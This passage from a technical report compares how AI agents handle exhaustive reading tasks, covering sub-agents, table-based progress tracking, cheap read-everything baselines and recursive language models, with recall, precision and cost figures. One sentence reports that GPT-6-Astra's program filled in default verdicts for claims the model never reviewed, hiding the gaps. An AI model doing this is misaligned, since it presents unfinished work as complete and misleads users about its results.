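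The run with sub-agents reached a recall of 79.7%, while GPT-6.1-Sol's filtering rules reached 17.7%. The two runs also differ in the model, the harness and the amount of reading, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of sub-agents. On half-size samples of this task, Opus runs averaged $44.35 and 129 minutes, while GPT-6.1-Sol runs averaged $2.58 and 28 minutes. Across the ten tasks, the read-everything baseline reached a similar recall to Opus without a lead agent, so thorough reading may matter more than how an agent organizes it.

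Reading also helped on the programming task, where most of the rejected programs pass the sample tests. Opus split the full collection into 104 batches and told its sub-agents that passing the samples was not evidence of correctness. It told them to write a simple, slow solution when in doubt and compare its results with the program's on random inputs. Opus returned 214 of the 221 rejected programs that had passed every sample, compared with 24 for GPT-6.1-Sol. But the judge had accepted 207 of the 501 programs on Opus's final list.

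### Errors in merging

A lead agent has to rely on its sub-agents' judgments about documents it hasn't read. In the half-size runs, 78% of Opus's correct answers came from documents whose text was shown to a Haiku sub-agent but never to Opus.

In the full contradiction run, the sub-agents marked 11,727 statements as contradicted and another 5,161 as possibly contradicted. Opus looked at 30 of the possible contradictions, judged about 23 to be real, and accepted all 5,161. According to the answer key, only 26.4% of the 5,161 were real contradictions.

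| Statements submitted | Number | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident labels only | 11,727 | 67.5% | 68.0% | 67.7% |
| Confident and uncertain labels | 16,888 | 54.9% | 79.7% | 65.0% |

The uncertain group added about 1,360 correct answers and 3,800 wrong ones, so only 26.4% of the added answers were correct. F1 fell because this share is below the break-even point of about 34%, which is half the F1 before they were added. The higher recall might still be worth the extra work for a user who plans to check every result.

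The mistake probably came more from Opus's lenient judgments than from the small sample. If 26.4% of the uncertain statements were contradictions, a random 30 would contain about eight, and 23 would be almost impossible. Errors in the answer key account for some of the difference. GPT-6.2-Sol judged that 36% of a small sample of Opus's false positives on this task were valid. If that rate applied here, about 53% of the uncertain group would qualify, still well below the 77% that Opus estimated. Checking more statements by the same standard would therefore probably not have helped much, but Opus could have had a stronger model reread the uncertain group, which was less than 2% of the collection.

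Opus made a different mistake with the medical notes. In one half-size run, it told its first 20 sub-agents that perhaps half of the notes contained an error, when the true share was 3.8%. They flagged 241 of the 2,338 notes. Opus then shuffled the notes and gave them to 20 new sub-agents, telling them that the error rate was unknown. They flagged 195. Opus reviewed the notes on which the two groups disagreed and some that both had flagged, and had 393 doubtful notes checked a third time. Its final list of 172 notes included 87 of the 90 in the answer key and 85 that were not in it.

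Both groups of sub-agents flagged 71 of those 85 false positives. If their false positives had been independent, they would have shared only about eight. Some of the 71 may be errors in the answer key, since GPT-6.2-Sol judged a third of a sample of Opus's false positives on this task to be valid. Two groups running the same model will also tend to make the same mistakes.

### Comparisons at equal cost

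For a given number of searches, sub-agents can actually use fewer tokens than a single agent, because a model processes its whole context again at every turn. Suppose each search adds 2,000 tokens. An agent that makes 24 searches in a row processes 2,000 tokens after the first, 4,000 after the second, and so on:

$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 24) = 600{,}000$$

Four sub-agents that make six searches each process far fewer:

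$$4 \times 2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 6) = 168{,}000$$

The saving in money is smaller, because providers charge less for input that they have recently processed, and the lead agent uses tokens too.

*CHART* (2026) measured a similar saving with a single agent that made several searches at once. It compared two copies of the same model, each with about 25 searches per question. The copy that made one search at a time processed 2.5 times as many input tokens as the copy that made about four per turn. The parallel copy also answered six more of the 150 questions correctly (4 percentage points), but that difference could easily be chance. The task did not require an exhaustive search.

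Studies that compare single agents with groups of agents often limit the number of steps. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) uses 66 WideSearch tasks and gives each system 30 steps in total. This is fairer than giving each agent a separate limit, such as the 200 steps per agent in *WebSwarm* (2026). But 30 steps is very few for WideSearch's large tables, and the models tested, GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen models with 7 and 27 billion parameters, are far weaker than current frontier models.

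*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) tested seven configurations with GPT-4.1 on ten benchmarks and found that token use differed even under shared step limits. Adding agents helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) compares ways of organizing groups of up to eight agents at equal computation. Its own system, ScaleMAS, outperformed every alternative, including one in which a lead agent delegates to sub-agents that each report back once. This suggests that a lead agent with sub-agents is not always the best design, but the comparison doesn't show whether a single agent with the same budget would do as well as a group.

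None of these tests compares a current frontier model with and without sub-agents on an exhaustive task at the same total cost. The contradiction task would suit this comparison. An evaluator could turn off sub-agents in Claude Code, run Opus 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 alone on the same $44 budget, and compare recall and precision.

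## Working through an explicit list or reading everything

An agent can also keep a list of the items or documents outside the model's context, in a file or a database, and work through it entry by entry. A program can then find and count the entries that still have no result, however full the model's context is. Dividing a search among sub-agents does not by itself show which parts are unfinished. Claude Opus 5.5 did something similar to keeping a list in its full contradiction run, when it checked that every document had a label.

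This works only if an entry stays empty until a model has judged it. GPT-6-Astra's program filled in a default verdict for every FEVEROUS claim the model had not reviewed, so its file of verdicts had no visible gaps.

### A table as the agent's memory

*Table-as-Search*, which a team at Alibaba published in February 2026, describes a web agent that keeps its progress in a database table. One set of columns identifies each item, another holds the conditions that the item must meet, and the rest hold the details that the user wants. Each cell has a value, is still pending, or has a mark showing that no value is needed. The search has five steps:

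1. A lead agent, the planner, works out the columns from the request and creates an empty table.
2. If the table has too few valid candidates, the planner writes several different searches based on the conditions. Sub-agents run them in parallel and add what they find as new rows.
3. If the table has enough candidates but some cells are empty, the planner retrieves the incomplete rows and assigns each one to a sub-agent, which looks up the missing values.
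4. After each round, the planner decides whether the table is complete. If it isn't, the planner goes back to finding rows or filling cells, until it reaches a limit on time or steps.
5. A database query exports the rows as the final answer.

The last step prevents the model from dropping an item while writing out a long table. The planner also doesn't have to hold all the rows in its context.

The Alibaba team compared this system with ReAct agents, which keep their plans and findings as running text. The table gives WideSearch results as percentages, averaged over four runs.

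| Model | Design | Membership F1 | Cell F1 | Row F1 | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single agent | 61.3 | 48.6 | 26.1 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary sub-agents | 68.0 | 56.6 | 33.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Table-as-Search | 74.7 | 60.5 | 36.7 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single agent | 62.1 | 49.9 | 26.9 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ordinary sub-agents | 55.4 | 45.7 | 26.3 | 1.9 |
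| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Table-as-Search | 66.8 | 52.7 | 29.1 | 2.2 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, membership recall rose from 64.0% with ordinary sub-agents to 72.4% with the table, and precision also rose. The benefit was greatest on large tables. On the hardest tasks, whose tables have more than 1,500 cells, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a cell F1 of 32.3% with the table and 21.4% without it. Whole-task success barely changed. The difference between 3.2% and 3.5% is only about two perfect tables in 800 runs.

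These Claude runs had extended reasoning ("thinking") turned off. With thinking on, Claude Sonnet 4 with ordinary sub-agents reached a cell F1 of 62.2% in Wong and colleagues' tests, slightly above the 60.5% in the table. Letting the model reason longer therefore helped about as much as giving it a database. *Table-as-Search* reports no run with both thinking and a database.

The paper also reports no test that removes only the table. Its ablation, which changes one component at a time, swaps the models instead. On a subset of the tasks, replacing a Qwen3-Max planner with the smaller Qwen3-30B cut cell F1 from 48.0% to 22.9%, so a table does not make up for a weak planner. The same replacement among the sub-agents cut cell F1 from 57.8% to 45.0%.

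The nearest control is the system with ordinary sub-agents. It made about as many tool calls or more, so extra searching probably doesn't explain the gain. But it also lacks the rule that assigns each incomplete row to a sub-agent and the program that does the final export. A cleaner test would keep the planner and that rule, but have the planner track its progress in ordinary notes.

### Rows that nobody added

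Empty cells in a table show which values are missing, but not whether entire rows are missing. One WideSearch task asks for all winners of the TED Prize from 2005 to 2015, with the title of each winner's talk and the host city. The planner split the years into two ranges and sent sub-agents to fill in the missing titles and cities. *Table-as-Search* counts 11 winners out of 11, which would be one for each year. However, its excerpts from two agents' tables show different winners for 2006, Lawrence Brilliant and Cameron Sinclair. If both are right, the actual number of winners is probably higher than 11.

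A request for a fixed number of items makes missing rows easier to notice, because the planner can compare the number of rows with the target. The Alibaba team's benchmark has 20 such requests, including one for 30 merchants that sell Adidas sneakers in Spain. On this benchmark, the table raised Claude Sonnet 4's membership F1 from 39.3% with ordinary sub-agents to 55.9%. The comparison is small, and the answer key includes correct results from the team's own agents.

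For an open-ended request, the agent needs an authoritative list to start from. Without one, it can build two tables from independent searches and use their overlap to estimate how many rows are missing. It can't read everything instead, because nobody has a complete list of web pages and reading them all would be impractical.

### Reading every document with a cheap model

A fixed collection comes with a complete list of what to read. Zhang and colleagues ran a read-everything baseline on MExAS that gave GPT-6-Luna batches of up to 20 documents and 60,000 tokens, with no planning, searching or filtering. The baseline made 12,687 model calls to cover one half-size sample of each of the ten collections.

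| System | Total cost for ten tasks | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna reading everything | $29 | 80.8 | 43.5 | 54.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol in Codex | $36 | 62.8 | 64.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-6-Astra in Codex | $173 | 69.6 | 65.0 | 61.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | $317 | 81.9 | 60.9 | 64.4 |

The baseline's recall was one point below Opus's, at less than a tenth of the cost. That difference means little because the baseline ran only once per task, while the agents' figures are averages over ten samples. The baseline also had higher recall than both GPT agents and cost less than either. It had the lowest F1 because so many of its answers were wrong.

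The cost is low because the model is cheap, not because it reads little. GPT-6-Luna processed 122.5 million new tokens, about 26 times as many as GPT-6.1-Sol, but its input costs $0.10 per million tokens. A year earlier, the same approach might have been far more expensive.

Whether plain reading is enough depends on the task. On CaseHOLD, the collection of court passages, the baseline found 56.0% of the wrong summaries and Opus found 34.2%. On the programming task, the baseline's recall was 78.7% and Opus's was 95.6%. Opus's sub-agents could run the programs they were judging, whereas GPT-6-Luna could only read them. Opus cost an average of $111 on that task, compared with 89 cents for the baseline.

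Zhang and colleagues suggest having a stronger agent review the baseline's answers and remove the wrong ones. They did not test this, but in the contradiction task the baseline returned about 10,000 of the 145,478 documents, so the stronger agent would have to read only about 7% of the collection.

The second pass could raise precision but not recall, because it would not include the contradictions that GPT-6-Luna had rejected. It would probably lower recall, since Opus recognized 88% of the contradictions in the 100-document sample. At that rate, recall on this task would fall from the baseline's 81.8% to about 72%. The gain in precision is harder to predict, because the first model has already accepted the wrong answers that reach the second, so they are likely to be harder to reject than typical documents.

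### What a missed item has to be worth

More thorough reading is worthwhile if the value $V$ of finding one more item exceeds the extra cost $C$ divided by the number $n$ of additional items it finds:

$$V > \frac{C}{n}$$

$C$ should include the time people spend checking the results. The half-size CaseHOLD sample has 25,290 passages, of which about 1,050 have a wrong summary. The estimates below assume that a person takes one minute to check a passage and costs $60 an hour.

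| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6-Luna reading everything |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost | $32.20 | $3.63 |
| Passages returned | about 390 | about 1,620 |
| Wrong summaries among them | about 360 | about 590 |
| Cost of checking the passages | about $390 | about $1,620 |

The baseline finds about 230 more wrong summaries. It saves $29 in model fees but adds about $1,220 in checking costs, so each additional wrong summary it finds costs about $5. A law firm would pay that if one wrong summary could embarrass it in court.

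The baseline still misses about 460. A person could find them by reading the other 23,700 or so passages for about $23,700, or at least $51 for each one found. The model's fee is a tiny part of the total in both cases. An effective second pass could therefore save far more in checking than it cost in tokens, but if it wrongly rejected some of the 590, the firm would lose some of the gain from the extra reading.

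### Splitting a long input by program

A single long text can also become a list of parts. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores the text as a variable in a Python session instead of in the main model's context. The main model receives only the text's length, a short opening excerpt and instructions for accessing the rest. It then writes code that can cut the text into pieces, call a model on each piece and save the results. To count spam messages, for example, the code could have a model label each message and then count the spam labels itself.

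An ordinary lead agent has to write out each sub-agent's task, but here a short loop can make thousands of calls. The loop also covers every piece of the text, unless the code that splits it has a mistake. Printed output is cut short so it doesn't fill the main model's context. The final answer can be longer than anything the model could write in one response.

The team tested this on 50 Oolong questions with inputs of about 131,000 tokens. They also wrote 20 harder questions, called Oolong-Pairs, which ask for combinations of entries in inputs of 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for calls on pieces of the input. The scores below are percentages.

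| Method | GPT-5, Oolong | Qwen3-Coder, Oolong | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole input | 44.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Code, with no calls on pieces | 36.0 | 43.5 | 43.9 | 17.3 |
| Code, with calls on pieces | 56.0 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 23.1 |

On Oolong, GPT-5 did worse with code alone than when it read the input directly, but it did better than direct reading when the code could also call a model on pieces of the input. A program can count labels, but it needs a model to assign them. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab observed that without those calls, models had to rely on keyword rules, much as the GPT agents did in MExAS.

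The 12-point gain over plain GPT-5 amounts to about six of the 50 questions, so its true size is uncertain. The average cost per question rose from $0.14 to $0.43, and some runs cost far more.

In another test, the models that handled the pieces could write code and make calls of their own. With three levels of calls, GPT-5's score rose to only 58.0% on Oolong but reached 76.0% on the pairs. Qwen3-Coder's Oolong score dropped from 48.0% to 32.0%. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and each extra level made such errors more likely.

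In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) place the text in files and let existing coding agents work on it with commands and programs. They report an average improvement of 17.3% over the best published results on several benchmarks. Wizwand lists a score of 37.46 for their method on Oolong's transcripts, but this score can't be compared with GPT-5's 58.7% on single episodes without knowing the model and input length used.

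Tests by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab suggest that whether it helps to put the text in a file instead of the prompt depends on the model. On Oolong, the open-source coding agent OpenCode scored 32.0% with GPT-5 when the text was in the prompt and 52.0% when it was in a file. With Qwen3-Coder, moving the text to a file lowered the score from 36.0% to 24.0%.

### Later tests of recursive models

Two later tests were less favorable. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran 20 Oolong questions once with each method, using inputs of at most 65,536 tokens. DeepSeek v3.2 scored zero when it read the text directly and 42.1% as a recursive model. According to Wang's notes, however, the plain model had found the answers but received no credit because it wrote long explanations instead of the required format. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how well either method reads.

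Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% to 60.0%. In one run it worked out a count but returned a line of Python code instead of the answer. A second level of calls lowered both models' scores further. Some inputs may also have been too short to benefit, since Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found a consistent advantage for GPT-5 only above about 16,000 tokens.

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* tested recursive models on Oolong's transcripts, using three open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The recursive models scored between 6.4% and 7.7%, while the paper's own system, DOLORES, which divides tasks into smaller steps, scored between 7.6% and 15.1%. One weakness of the recursive models was that they gave large counting jobs to sub-models, which counted unreliably, when they could have had them judge each item separately and used code to count the results.

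DOLORES used 12.9 times as many tokens on average across four benchmarks. To check whether the extra tokens explained its lead, the team gave the strongest competitor on each benchmark a similar number of tokens and took a majority vote over its answers. The competitors' scores changed by at most 2.4 points.

DOLORES also used five to ten examples per benchmark, written by its designers, of how to break down a task. Without these examples, its Oolong score with Qwen3-32B fell from 13.2% to 3.6%. The models tested could follow a good breakdown but were poor at devising one themselves.

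### When the parts depend on one another

Splitting the input works best when a model can judge each piece separately. Whether a text message is spam usually doesn't depend on the messages around it. But when a *Critical Role* player takes back a move and rolls again, separate calls may count both rolls if the split falls between them. Overlapping pieces would reduce this problem, but the program would then have to remove duplicates.

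Questions that require comparing items can multiply the work, but the recursive models' results on Oolong-Pairs show that models can sometimes answer them. When a pair qualifies based on its two members' labels, a model can label each entry once and a program can then compare the labels with very little computation.

A model may have to read two medical notes together to tell whether they contradict each other, because no simple label can determine this. GPT-6-Luna read the 2,338 notes in the half-size MedQA+ sample for 46 cents. Those notes form about 2.7 million pairs, and reading each pair separately would cost over $1,000 at the same cost per note. Comparing only notes about the same disease would be much cheaper, but it would miss any contradiction between notes about different diseases.
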